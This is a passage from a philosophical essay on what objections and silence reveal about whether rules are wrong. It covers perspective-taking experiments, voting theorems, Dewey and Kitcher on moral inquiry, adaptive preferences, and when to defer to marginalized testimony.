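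The researchers then tested this in 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers, for example by reading emotions from photographs of faces or postures, or by trying to tell real smiles from fake ones. In most of the next nine, they predicted the tastes or opinions of a romantic partner or of a stranger they had just met. The researchers told some participants to imagine being the other person and let others use any method they liked.

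Across all 25 experiments, people who imagined another person's perspective were slightly less accurate than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). The average person who did this scored lower than roughly 59 per cent of the control group. Results varied between experiments. In one test on 21 opinion statements, people who imagined being their partner got an average of 6.00 exactly right, compared with 4.89 in the control group. The next experiment used the same statements and the advantage disappeared, with an average of 4.03 for those who imagined being their partner and 4.64 for the control group.

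Imagining did make people less self-centred in some of the tests. But this improves accuracy only if they replace their own view with something better. Married people tend to have similar opinions, so a wife who assumes her husband agrees with her will often be right.

The final experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements, either all 20 or half of them. The partners answered in words, so the predictors still had to work out the numerical ratings. The researchers then separated the couples and collected the ratings and predictions.

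| What the predictor did first | Average number exactly right, out of 20 | Average number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined being the partner | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Random guessing would get about three right. The difference in the number right between imagining and doing nothing in particular could be due to chance, but people who imagined were also further off on average, and that difference was statistically significant. Asking about half of the statements improved predictions only for that half, partly because the statements were deliberately unrelated, so knowing one answer was little help in predicting the others.

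Predictors had almost no idea how well they had done. On average, they thought they had about 14 answers right when they had about 6. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, those who had asked about everything gave 7.55 and those who had imagined gave 7.05, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only this last experiment compared asking with imagining, and only about 20 couples used each method. But the advantage of asking was large, and it would be surprising if asking people did not help. The poor results for imagining have much broader support. Eyal and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Zhou and others in which participants guessed how someone felt about a series of images. They did much better when they saw the images themselves than when they watched a video of the person's face. Sharing a situation can therefore be informative, if people really share it. A sighted person who walks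 around a room in a blindfold learns little about lifelong blindness, and Janie might learn just as little about Elsabeth's life from an afternoon in a wheelchair.

Predicting a spouse's opinions is also easier to score than recognising a wrong. The partner's own rating was the correct answer by definition, whereas someone who complains of an injustice can be mistaken about it. The experiment supports asking affected people what they think and feel, but it can't show that their opinions are true. Eyal and colleagues add that people may lie or not know what they think or feel. They also say that imagining another person's perspective might remind a politician to consider what she already knows about citizens' views before she proposes a policy, though they did not test this.

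### Able to learn, but unlikely to

The dispute is easier to settle if one separates what outsiders can learn from what they are likely to learn without being told. Lerner's example and Dror's account of wrongdoing make a good case that outsiders can learn to recognise and explain most wrongs. Outsiders cannot fully know how a wrong feels, but that knowledge matters more for judging a wrong's severity than for recognising it. On this reading, the advantage of affected people is largely that they are more likely to recognise a wrong without being told.

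It is still a strong tendency. The couples had been together for an average of ten years, yet predictors who did not ask averaged fewer than five right answers out of twenty. A legislator usually knows far less about the people a law affects. What she sees of them may also mislead her, because people with little power often have reason to hide what they think. Tilton cites Collins's observation that Black people sometimes act out a stereotype to avoid attention. An employer who sees only that performance has evidence that the stereotype is true. He could find out that it is false, but he has no particular reason to check.

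*Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a short essay on a Cardiff University blog, argues that inquirers have reason to seek out evidence from oppressed people, and that they can use social position as a proxy for advantages in knowledge they cannot observe. ("Zetetic" means related to inquiry.) If a college knows nothing about two students except that one uses a wheelchair, it should ask that student first about access to the building. If it learns that the other has spent years recording access problems and interviewing disabled students, it has good reason to ask both.

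## What do objections do for a society that may be mistaken?

A college planning a new building can ask Elsabeth about the doors before construction starts. Most objections come later, when people already live under a rule and say that something is wrong. The rule-makers may treat these complaints as grumbling from people who lost the argument, or as evidence about whether the rule was a good one.

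Elizabeth Anderson's *The epistemology of democracy* (2006) compares three accounts of how democracies arrive at good decisions, two based on mathematical theorems and one from Dewey. Anderson prefers Dewey's because it explains why three familiar features of democracy are useful: citizens have different experiences, they discuss as well as vote, and they can respond to a decision afterwards through elections and protests. Dewey's is the only one of the three accounts in which dissenters still have something useful to contribute after the vote.

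### Two theorems about groups

Bright used the Condorcet jury theorem to defend majority opinion within a marginalized group. The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct, and shows how voters who are only fairly reliable as individuals can be very reliable as a majority.

Suppose three people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently. All three will be right 21.6 per cent of the time (0.6³), and exactly two will be right 43.2 per cent of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With five people, the figure rises to 68.3 per cent.

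Under the theorem, dissenters have little to say after the count. Suppose 101 such voters split 56 to 45, and both options seemed equally likely to be correct beforehand. Each vote for an option multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. The winning side has eleven more votes, so the odds that it is right are 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1. A member of the minority who accepts the theorem's assumptions should conclude that she was almost certainly mistaken. The majority has no reason to hear from her again, because the count already includes her vote.

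The theorem also applies regardless of who the voters are. As Fuerstein (2019) points out in *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth*, it does not rule out giving the decision to a smaller and more competent group. Eleven experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time will reach the correct decision by majority vote about 99 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the 101 ordinary voters.

Differences between people matter more in the second theorem, known as "diversity trumps ability", which Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. According to the theorem, a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers, under several conditions. The problem must be hard enough that no single person always finds the best answer. Each person must be fairly competent, which means getting stuck at only a limited number of answers. For every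 answer short of the best, someone in the pool of candidates must be able to find an improvement. Finally, the group must be reasonably large and come from a large pool.

The result depends on where people get stuck. The most capable people tend to approach a problem in similar ways, so they often get stuck at the same answer and cannot help one another. Members of a more varied group are less likely to all get stuck at the same answer.

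Disagreement is useful in this model while the group is searching, because anyone who sees a better answer can improve the group's answer. But all the problem-solvers judge answers by the same standard, and they stop only when none of them can find an improvement, so no objections remain. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who uses the theorem to defend democracy, illustrates it with a community that wants to reduce muggings on a bridge. Fuerstein observes that nobody in this example disputes that fewer muggings would be better. In politics, people often disagree about whether there is a problem and who should bear the burden of solving it.

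### Decisions as experiments

For Dewey, inquiry begins when people find that there is "something the matter" with an arrangement. The change they propose amounts to a hypothesis that they will find life more satisfactory afterward, and they test it by making the change. A vote therefore decides what a society will try next but leaves open whether the policy is good. Objections from the people living under the policy are among the results of the trial.

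Before a decision, the variety of citizens' experiences therefore helps a society find out what is wrong and what might help. Afterwards, it helps the society judge the outcome, because the policy affects people differently and a government that hears only from those who benefit will misjudge it. For this reason, Anderson treats both protests and regular elections as feedback.

Dewey offers no theorem and doesn't say how often a democracy will be right. Festenstein's *Does Dewey have an “epistemic argument” for democracy?* cites two authoritative readers of Dewey, Robert Westbrook and Cheryl Misak, among those who doubt that he has a real argument that democracy produces knowledge and think he offers little more than hopeful assertions. Festenstein disagrees and finds one such argument in Dewey's reply to Lippmann. On this argument, experts who govern without answering to the public become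 a separate class and so no longer know what the public needs from them, which is some of the knowledge that was meant to qualify them to rule.

Surveys help experts find out what people need, but they cover only what the experts have thought of asking, whereas people who complain choose the subject themselves.

### The firewood ban

Anderson's main example, from field research by the economist Bina Agarwal, concerns village groups that manage forests in India and Nepal. Women gathered most of the firewood but made up less than 10 per cent of the groups' members. To protect the forests, groups banned collecting firewood. Households still had to cook, so the women had to find wood elsewhere. Some who had spent one to two hours a day gathering it now spent four to five.

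The women said that the forests could bear more use than the rules allowed, and outside experts agreed. Women also kept collecting wood despite the bans, which led some groups to change. A group with hardly any women at its meetings could ignore women's opinions more easily than it could ignore many of them breaking a rule.

The case fits Dewey's account better than either theorem. The men who dominated the groups did not do the gathering, so they were likely to overlook the same things, and adding more men would not have corrected this. Including women from the start would have helped, as Hong and Page's theorem suggests. But even a meeting of the whole village could only have guessed how much longer the women would have to walk. The ban added about three hours a day, which people could measure only once it was in force.

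The women objected that the ban took up a great deal of their time, which they knew from daily experience, and that the forest could supply more wood without harm. Outside experts also reached the second conclusion, which supports Dror's view that outsiders can learn what affected people know. The groups could have consulted an expert without listening to any women, but they would first have had to suspect that the ban was stricter than necessary. Men who did not gather firewood had little reason to suspect this.

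The experts' agreement also makes the example unusually easy to judge. Breaking the ban is ambiguous by itself, because a trader who cuts wood to sell in town breaks it too. But the women made a claim about trees that others could check. Someone who says that a whole practice is unjust may have no comparable expert to call on.

### What counts as a successful decision?

The villagers presumably agreed that they wanted both a lasting forest and fuel for cooking. Learning from experience is harder when people disagree about what a good result would be. Many writers who defend democracy for the quality of its decisions say that it "tracks the truth", meaning that it tends towards answers that are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. Dewey is often counted as a forerunner of this view, but Fuerstein argues that he rejected it.

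According to Fuerstein, Dewey thought a political decision was correct if citizens across society would still be satisfied with it after living with it, knowing the relevant facts and thinking it over. A majority can be wrong by this standard, because what people want now may differ from what they would endorse after trying it. So there is a correct answer to discover, but it depends on how people would experience the result.

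Fuerstein's example is same-sex marriage in the United States. Support rose from 31 per cent in 2004 to 61 per cent in 2019, while opposition fell from 60 per cent to 31. The arguments for equality had hardly changed since the 1960s, when gay Americans began to state their dissatisfaction more publicly and forcefully. Fuerstein thinks opinion changed largely because people were now living in a society where gay couples were visible and had more rights. Some Americans had also expected children to suffer, a fear that psychologists now widely reject. He presents this only as a suggestive story. The polls can't show how far new rights changed opinion and how far changing opinion produced the new rights, and in Fuerstein's own account each encouraged the other.

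On this reading of Dewey, objections matter more than they would if democracy tracked an independent truth. An objection is still evidence that a decision may be mistaken. But if people who know the facts and have thought about them remain dissatisfied, their dissatisfaction is also part of what makes the decision a mistake. Fuerstein applies this to workers who lose their jobs to automation or foreign competition. Economists might propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to replace the lost wages. Some workers also lost a sense of purpose or companionship, which the payment would not replace, so they could understand the policy and still object to it.

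A reader who rejects Dewey's standard can still accept much of this. Fuerstein notes that someone who cares about happiness or personal autonomy would also have reason to consult people widely, because what makes them happy or free varies with their circumstances. An obvious problem with Dewey's standard is that people can be satisfied with a bad arrangement for a very long time. Requiring satisfaction across the whole society helps, because the contentment of slaveholders is then not enough, but it helps less if the people whom the arrangement harms have also learned to be content.

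### Kitcher's method

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has tried to turn Dewey's general idea into a procedure for moral questions. *Naturalising Kant* (Kitcher, 2022) summarises the method, and his book *Moral Progress* (2021) sets it out at greater length. He derived it from three historical changes that he considers clear improvements: the abolition of slavery in the Americas, the expansion of opportunities for women, and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. In all three, he says, people in power ignored or dismissed certain kinds of complaint. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, said that there is no progress without struggle, and Kitcher hopes that better methods of moral inquiry could one day make that remark obsolete.

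The method begins with actual complaints. Kellogg's (2022) review of the book, *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists the book's eleven principles. Under the first, a situation is provisionally problematic if anyone resents the fact that accepted morality permits it. This test is deliberately easy to meet, so it would count the resentment of a factory owner who has to pay for safer machinery as well as that of the workers in danger.

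No society has time to investigate every complaint, so the next step is to rank them by urgency. Priority goes to those where action would bring the most relief if the complaint were justified. An inquiry then tests whether a complaint is justified, and the search for a remedy begins only if it is.

Three conditions apply throughout. The discussion should represent every perspective of the people affected. It should rely on well-supported information, not disputed premises. Participants should try to see the issue from one another's perspectives while looking for an outcome that all of them can tolerate. In the factory, the owner would have to put his case to the workers with the accident records in front of everyone. His complaint would probably fail, although he might show that a cheaper guard works just as well.

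Kitcher regards this discussion as an ideal against which people can measure real ones, but he also wants people to use it. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Julia Hermann reports that he called France's Citizens' Convention on Climate a good start. He also suggests that individuals who cannot assemble all the affected people should try to simulate the discussion those people would have. The experiments by Eyal and colleagues are a reason for caution, because people who imagined their partner's point of view predicted the partner's opinions poorly and did not realise it. Kitcher's proposal to educate people from childhood to engage with others' views might help, but they would still do better to ask the affected people when they can.

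### Complaints that nobody hears or nobody makes

William James wrote that "the cries of the wounded" would save moral philosophers from error. Kitcher thinks this was too optimistic, because a society can fail to learn from the wounded in two ways.

The first is exclusion, in which people complain but those with power do not listen. Kellogg's review gives the example of Virginia Louise Minor, who tried to register to vote in St. Louis in 1872. Officials turned her away, and she took her case to the Supreme Court. Her objection was clear, but the nine justices who ruled on it were all men, the group that could already vote, and they declined to read the Constitution as giving women the vote.

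Kitcher calls the other failure false consciousness. It occurs when a society's morality reserves certain kinds of life for one group, and at least some outsiders who could live them well accept the restriction. For example, a woman with the talent to be a surgeon may sincerely believe that women shouldn't be surgeons. Philosophers also discuss such cases as adaptive preferences, meaning preferences that have narrowed to fit bad circumstances.

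False consciousness can make exclusion worse. When most women seem content, opponents of change can portray the few who complain as unnatural and unrepresentative of other women. Kitcher therefore argues that societies should also periodically review their assumptions about which lives suit which people, whether or not anyone complains. Where argument does not settle the matter, he thinks people who want to try a forbidden way of life should be free to do so, and everyone can see what happens. John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor had proposed experiments of this kind to test Victorian beliefs about women.

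Lane (2023), in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, doubts that Kitcher is entitled to this safeguard. The doubt concerns why the changes produced by Kitcher's method count as improvements. Lane interprets Kitcher as holding that they are improvements simply because the method produced them, much as the result of a fair lottery is fair whoever wins. The alternative is that the method tends to find changes that would be improvements anyway, much as a well-run trial tends to convict the guilty.

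Suppose everyone in a society, including every woman, accepts that women belong at home. Kitcher's method starts from complaints, and here nobody complains, so he cannot say what is wrong. He might reply that women hold this belief only because men taught it to them. Lane answers that a belief with a bad origin could still survive a fair discussion. So Kitcher must either accept that a society without complaints has no duty to change, or appeal to a moral standard beyond his method. Lane prefers the first option and adds that people hardly ever discover a moral problem unless somebody tells them about it.

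This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks moral progress consists only of following the method, but it is a weaker argument against holding the reviews. If a society remembers restrictions that few people minded until someone tried living without them, and that hardly anyone wanted back afterward, it has ordinary evidence that a lack of objections can be misleading. It can act on that evidence without first deciding what makes moral claims true.

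### The limits of conversation

*Moral Progress* includes a comment by the political philosopher Amia Srinivasan, "The Limits of Conversation". *Progresso morale ed evoluzione* (Testini, 2024), a critical discussion in Italian, reports two objections from it.

One objection is that Kitcher builds a moral conclusion into his method. People who treat one another with deep mutual respect have already accepted that they are moral equals, which is what defenders of slavery denied. Kitcher replies that morality arose because people respond too little to one another's needs, and that his method continues the work morality has always done. Testini doubts that morality's original function should have this authority, since morality has probably acquired other functions, perhaps including dividing people into camps.

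Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, extend the objection to Anderson, who also wants inquirers to be receptive to others "in their full humanity". They still defend the assumption of equality because, they argue, it helps large groups of strangers cooperate, and does so best when people hold it for its own sake. This argument is meant to give people confidence in the assumption without proving it.

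The firewood case suggests that equality matters a great deal, because people can accept an objection as information while giving almost no weight to the person who makes it. Even men who cared nothing for the women could have used the news that the forest could supply more wood. But they would have had to care about the women to count three extra hours of work a day as a reason to change the rule.

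Kitcher's demand for respect also makes it hard to decide who may take part. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, sees a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. Abolition affects slaveholders, for example, but they will not tolerate it if they join the discussion as they are. If only sympathetic slaveholders may join, the discussion no longer represents everyone.

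Srinivasan's other objection is that much moral progress has come mainly through power rather than conversation. On this view, the dominated relied more on taking some of their rulers' power than on persuading them. Kitcher concedes that struggles for power, including violent ones, were central to his three historical changes, but answers that he aims to make such struggles less necessary in future.

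Testini thinks this reply overlooks protests, boycotts, sit-ins and civil disobedience, which are neither violence nor the kind of discussion Kitcher describes. Kitcher does mention such actions, but mainly as ways of revealing a possible problem for discussion. Testini objects that people sometimes know a practice is wrong and still do nothing about it, as many in Britain apparently did with slavery, and that more information would not move them. Testini quotes a later essay in which Anderson argues that the powerful will not listen to those below them until they can no longer impose their wishes.

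Kellogg thinks neither conversation nor power explains how people come to change preferences that seemed fixed. He thinks conflict can change such preferences by changing what a dispute is about. His example is Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor who challenged the law by helping patients to die and went to prison for it in 1999. Before that, the two sides had argued mostly about whether such a death was suicide or homicide. Afterwards, other considerations entered the debate, and several places came to permit assisted death under specific conditions.

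Testini's point seems right, and the firewood case supports it. When women kept gathering wood, they showed the groups that something was wrong with the ban and also made it harder to enforce. Even a group that already knew how far the women were walking, and did not much care, would have had to decide what to do about a rule the women would not obey.

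## How much does an objection, or the lack of one, prove?

The women who broke the firewood ban turned out to be right about the forest. But other people object to rules that do them no wrong, and some live under a bad rule for years without complaining. Anyone who wants to learn from objections needs some idea of how often people object to harmless rules and how often they keep quiet about bad ones.

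### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a town council rents homes to many of its residents, and 10 per cent of its housing policies are wrong. Tenants object to 60 per cent of the wrong policies. They also object to 10 per cent of the others, perhaps because they misread a letter or dislike the inconvenience. A councillor who hears an objection to a new policy can use Bayes' rule, the formula that Wu's doctors used, to work out the chance that the policy is wrong:

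(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.40

Out of 1,000 policies, tenants object to 60 of the 100 wrong ones and to 90 of the 900 others, so 60 of the 150 policies that draw an objection are wrong. An objection therefore raises the chance that a policy is wrong from 10% to 40%, but the policy is still more likely to be fine. The councillor should take the tenant's objection seriously without assuming that she is right.

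If nobody objects, the policy is one of the remaining 850, of which 40 are wrong. The chance that it is wrong falls from 10 per cent to about 5, so silence is mildly reassuring.

Now suppose tenants fear that the council will evict them for complaining, so they object to only 10 per cent of the wrong policies and 5 per cent of the others. If they don't object to a policy, the chance that it is wrong is about 9.5 per cent, almost the same as before, so the councillor learns almost nothing from the lack of complaints.

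Fear can make an objection weaker or stronger evidence, depending on which complaints it suppresses:

| Situation | Objections to wrong policies | Objections to other policies | Chance of a wrong after an objection | Chance of a wrong after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants speak freely | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Fear stops most complaints | 10% | 5% | 18% | 9.5% |
| Fear stops nearly all mistaken complaints | 10% | 1% | 53% | 9% |

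In the last row, fear reduces mistaken complaints to a tenth of their former number but justified ones only to a sixth. A complaint is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than in a relaxed town, although nearly half of complaints are still mistaken. Silence is almost useless as evidence in both rows where tenants are afraid.

Further objections add evidence if people reach them independently. In the town without fear, a second tenant who objected separately would raise the chance from 40 to 80 per cent. If she signed her neighbour's letter instead, the increase would be much smaller. The women in Lin Farley's group agreed on the term "sexual harassment" together, so their agreement was not independent. But each had experienced something like it before they met, and those experiences were separate pieces of evidence.

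### False alarms

When a reform takes something away from people, they are likely to object far more often than the council's tenants do, even if the reform is fair. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, considers a group of men who complain that women are taking their jobs. The men may be sincere, and losing a job is painful whoever gets it next. But men used to an advantage will probably resent losing it even if the new hiring rules are fair. Suppose they would complain 90 per cent of the time if the rules wronged them, and 80 per cent of the time if the rules merely made them compete on equal terms. If we initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the rules wronged them, their complaint would raise it to just over 11 per cent.

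Chamberlain thinks we should believe the women, who deny that the change is unjust. Men as a group are not marginalized, so this loss is unlikely to be one of a series of related harms. The women know what it is like to get jobs that employers had unjustly refused to many other women. This is a good reason to believe them, but a listener who didn't know the history of employment could not tell from the testimony alone which group to believe. An individual man might also have a valid grievance about how a particular employer treated him.

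Other objectors bear a real harm that is justified. A drunk driver who loses his licence may lose his job as well, and a quarantine may keep a healthy traveller from her father's funeral. Both can truthfully say they are harmed, but to show that they are wronged they need a further premise, such as that the harm is undeserved or that a milder rule would work as well. The village women had such a premise, because the forest could supply more wood than the ban allowed. The traveller may not know whether she has one. She knows better than anyone how missing the funeral affects her, but an epidemiologist is more likely to know how many infections the quarantine prevents.

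### Preferences that adapt

People can also fail to object because they have stopped wanting what they cannot have. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), called such preferences "adaptive" and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He was criticizing the form of utilitarianism that judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him. What Kitcher calls false consciousness works similarly.

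In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes several Indian women who put up with serious harm. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and had no idea that it violated her rights. She later left and began helping other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not protest, and Nussbaum believes she did not even see the arrangement as wrong.

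Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, because they knew no other way to live and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food, and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. An official who judged the village by its complaints would have wrongly concluded that life there was getting worse.

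These cases make it hard to treat every existing preference as equally good evidence of what people need. Nussbaum also rejects the opposite extreme, that people's wants have no bearing on what is good for them. She gives weight to the village women's happiness with the changes and to their unwillingness to go back. That is better evidence than their earlier contentment, since they have now lived both ways. It isn't conclusive, because people can adapt to a new arrangement just as they did to the old one, and critics accuse such programmes of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas of what was right.

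### Accepting the best of a bad set of options

Another possible explanation for Jayamma's silence is that she knew the wages were unfair but decided not to waste energy on something she couldn't change. The philosopher Serene Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, warns that outsiders often can't tell which explanation is right, and are too ready to assume that poor women have absorbed a low opinion of themselves.

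She gives the example of a teenage girl who leaves school to marry a man her parents have chosen. There are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some economic security. The girl may dream of a career, but she cannot create a fairer economy by herself, and refusing the match might leave her destitute. Her choice is evidence that marriage is her best option, but it is very weak evidence about whether her options are fair, and it is no sign that she thinks they are.

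A wrong diagnosis can do harm. If policymakers decide that such girls lack ambition, they may try to raise the girls' aspirations when the problem is violence at school or a lack of work. Khader reports that some programmes have harmed girls who leave school early by denying them microcredit, small loans that might have given them an income. She would remove the option of early marriage only if it were replaced by a realistic alternative that the girl herself recognised as one.

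Khader still thinks public institutions should sometimes intervene when deprivation has shaped what people want, but without denying their capacity to make decisions, according to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Her caution also suggests a practical way to learn the reasons for girls' choices about school, which lecturing them about their self-image would not reveal. If they stay in school once it is safe and leads to paid work, their earlier choices reflected their circumstances and not a belief that girls don't need education.

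### Self-blame, exhaustion and lost hope

Some people do absorb the low opinion that others have of them. Engelstad (2025), in *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression*, cites the psychologist John Jost's finding that 40 to 50 per cent of members of disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show an unconscious bias against their own group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such biases are quick associations and a person's result often changes from one study to the next. Someone could also show this bias and still object strongly to how she is treated.

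Self-blame discourages objection more directly. The philosopher Susan Brison, who survived a rape and attempted murder, wrote that women who blame themselves for an assault may find this less painful than believing they could be attacked anywhere, at any time, simply for being women. A woman who thinks she brought an assault on herself has less reason to report what men do to women, and the comfort of that belief gives her a reason to keep it.

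Exhaustion can delay an objection for years. Engelstad imagines a poor single mother who is too tired to ask why she gets so little support, so she blames herself. When her child is older and she has more time, she begins to wonder why nurseries cost so much and why her employer was so unhelpful whenever the child was ill, and then she starts to campaign. A government that surveyed mothers of small children might hear few objections from women in her position until the policy no longer affected them.

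The obstacle that gives the article its title is epistemic hopelessness, the feeling that there is no point in even trying to understand one's situation. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) A person who concludes that protest would fail has noticed the wrong and could describe it to someone she trusted, but a person who has given up on understanding may be unable to. Engelstad draws on the philosopher Jonathan Lear's account of the Crow, a Native American people whose move to a reservation ended the buffalo hunting and ritual warfare around which they had organised their lives. They had lost so much of what gave their lives meaning that they found it hard even to say what was wrong with the new life or how it could be better.

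Groups can help with this, as they did for Carmita Wood. People who meet others with the same troubles are less likely to dismiss their own experience, and challenging an authority together is safer. But Engelstad warns that a group can also make its members too confident, in which case they would miss fewer wrongs but raise more mistaken objections.

A decision-maker can make silence more informative by making it easier to object. If the council promised not to evict anyone for complaining, took complaints anonymously and visibly acted on the good ones, a year without complaints would be some evidence that its policies were sound. If it had ignored complaints for ten years, the same silence might only mean that tenants had given up. Some beings cannot object however they are treated, so their silence is not evidence that they are treated well.

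### Taking someone's word for it

When someone objects, the listener has to decide how far to accept what she says. To defer to someone is to accept their judgement as your own because of who they are or what they have lived through. Chamberlain argues that people who are not marginalized should usually defer to marginalized people about the injustices they experience.

In the summer of 2022, Chamberlain and a colleague taught a ten-week philosophy course in a men's prison in South East England. A prisoner whom Chamberlain calls Nick said that nobody had offered him a boiled egg in his several years inside, and that this was a real injustice. Chamberlain believed him, though Nick gave no reasons and Chamberlain still can't fully explain what made this unjust. He suspects the kitchen had a sensible excuse, such as the difficulty of boiling eggs safely for so many people. But he thinks a small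 deprivation can be humiliating when it comes on top of many others, in a way that someone outside prison can hardly imagine.

He builds on Savannah Pearlman and Elizabeth Williams, who argued in 2022 for a duty to defer in such cases. They thought marginalized people could generally give reasons for their judgements, though listeners should not always demand those reasons. Chamberlain disagrees that people can generally give reasons, because they often feel that something is wrong well before they can say why, and may lack the concepts to explain it. A listener who insisted on hearing reasons first would have turned Wood away, as the unemployment office did.

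He supports this with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's experiments, in which people condemned strange actions but could not explain why. This evidence supports less than he needs. Haidt designed the actions to be offensive yet harmless, so one natural explanation is that many participants had no good reason to condemn them. If people can be equally unable to explain themselves whether they have detected a wrong or are merely disgusted, that inability should count neither for nor against their verdict.

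Some philosophers object to deference on moral questions even when the speaker is right. Alison Hills argues that someone who accepts a moral judgement on trust may know it is true without understanding it, and so cannot explain it or apply it to a new case. Chamberlain replies with an example from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which a man called Peter opposes racism and sexism but is bad at recognising them. The women he lives with tell him three male flatmates are racist and sexist and should leave. If the women have judged carefully, Peter does better to believe them than to wait until he can see it for himself, and believing them may help him understand later.

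The duty has exceptions. If the women accused only non-white men, for example, Peter should remember the racist stereotype of such men as sexual predators, which Angela Davis accused Susan Brownmiller of relying on. He might then suspend judgement and investigate.

We have the most reason to believe Nick about how much the missing eggs mattered to him. Whether it was unjust never to serve them depends partly on what the kitchen could have done, and Nick may have known no more about that than his teacher did.

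### Who gets into the room

In practice, people often defer to someone much less affected than Nick. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a call with Helen, a freelance journalist who had decided not to pitch a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. She offered it to him instead. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood Helen had in mind. He thinks that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

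Táíwò's own history illustrates this selection. In 1965 the United States changed its immigration law to favour skilled workers, which helped his parents enter the country. Their skills also gave him advantages at school that helped him reach university. He notes that about 112,000 Nigerian Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. The people who reach newsrooms and conference rooms tend to have the advantages whose absence makes others in their group worse off. Deferring to them can lead to what he calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources.

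Selection also affects what a listener can learn from silence. If a university asks its Black professors whether the local police are a problem and none complains, it has learned little about how police treat Black teenagers across town.

Táíwò accepts that a person in the room may still know more than the others there. He wants people to change who is in the room, and offers the residents' response to the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, as a model. In April 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River. Within a month residents reported that it was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe, and later produced a report that put lead levels within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents recruited scientists with their own laboratories and gave their neighbours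 sample kits. The tests showed that the official report was wrong.

Flint's residents had noticed that something was wrong, but they could not measure lead by smell. They needed the scientists to provide proof that the state could not dismiss, rather than to defer to them. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch in water supply was African American, like many of the people who drank the water, so deferring to him because of his race would have made matters worse.

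This criticism does not apply to every kind of deference. Chamberlain, for example, went to the prison and heard about the food from a prisoner. But the men who sign up for a philosophy course may not be typical prisoners, and others may not have minded the eggs.

### Giving weight without deferring

In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole deny that standpoint theory requires people to defer, even to the right person. They think people must defer on a question only if they could not in principle find out the truth for themselves, and that members of dominant groups can come to understand oppression. They accept that people may defer for convenience, as most do to climate scientists.

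Tilton and Toole discuss an example from Pearlman and Williams in which a non-binary person says that marking gender-neutral bathrooms with pictures of mermaids, aliens or superheroes is harmful, even when it is well meant. Pearlman and Williams hold that a listener who is not transgender should accept this even without reasons. Tilton and Toole reply that the listener then has the right answer but can't explain it. If a colleague asks why the signs are harmful, she can only refer him to the person who told her. She is also unlikely to notice the next case, which may have nothing to do with signs. If she makes a habit of deferring, she will learn little, and marginalized people will have to do all the work of explaining.

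Tilton and Toole propose that listeners give marginalized people's testimony "special weight" on subjects where their experience is relevant, and treat a surprising claim as a reason to find out more. This also applies to claims that progressive listeners dislike. A marginalized person who rejects the usual feminist or anti-racist view may have absorbed a false ideology, but Tilton and Toole advise caution before saying so. If activists explain away every such disagreement, they will never discover their own mistakes. The same caution would help with Bright's worry that educated people decide what marginalized people really think.

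The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Pearlman and Williams say that a person who defers stops seeking other opinions, which is what Tilton and Toole criticise. Chamberlain wants listeners to begin by trusting the speaker and then examine the claim together, and he accepts that they may find no injustice. The two sides still disagree about what to believe in the meantime. In the invented example, a single objection justifies a 40 per cent suspicion, which is a good reason to investigate but well short of belief. An objection from a careful witness with relevant experience would justify a stronger suspicion.

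A listener can often act on an objection before settling whether it is right, but the more the remedy would burden other people, the more the listener should find out first. A prison could serve boiled eggs once a month without deciding whether their absence was an injustice, and an office could change its bathroom signs in an afternoon. Peter's flatmates were asking for something more serious, since three people would lose their home if the accusation were false.

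### Seeking evidence first

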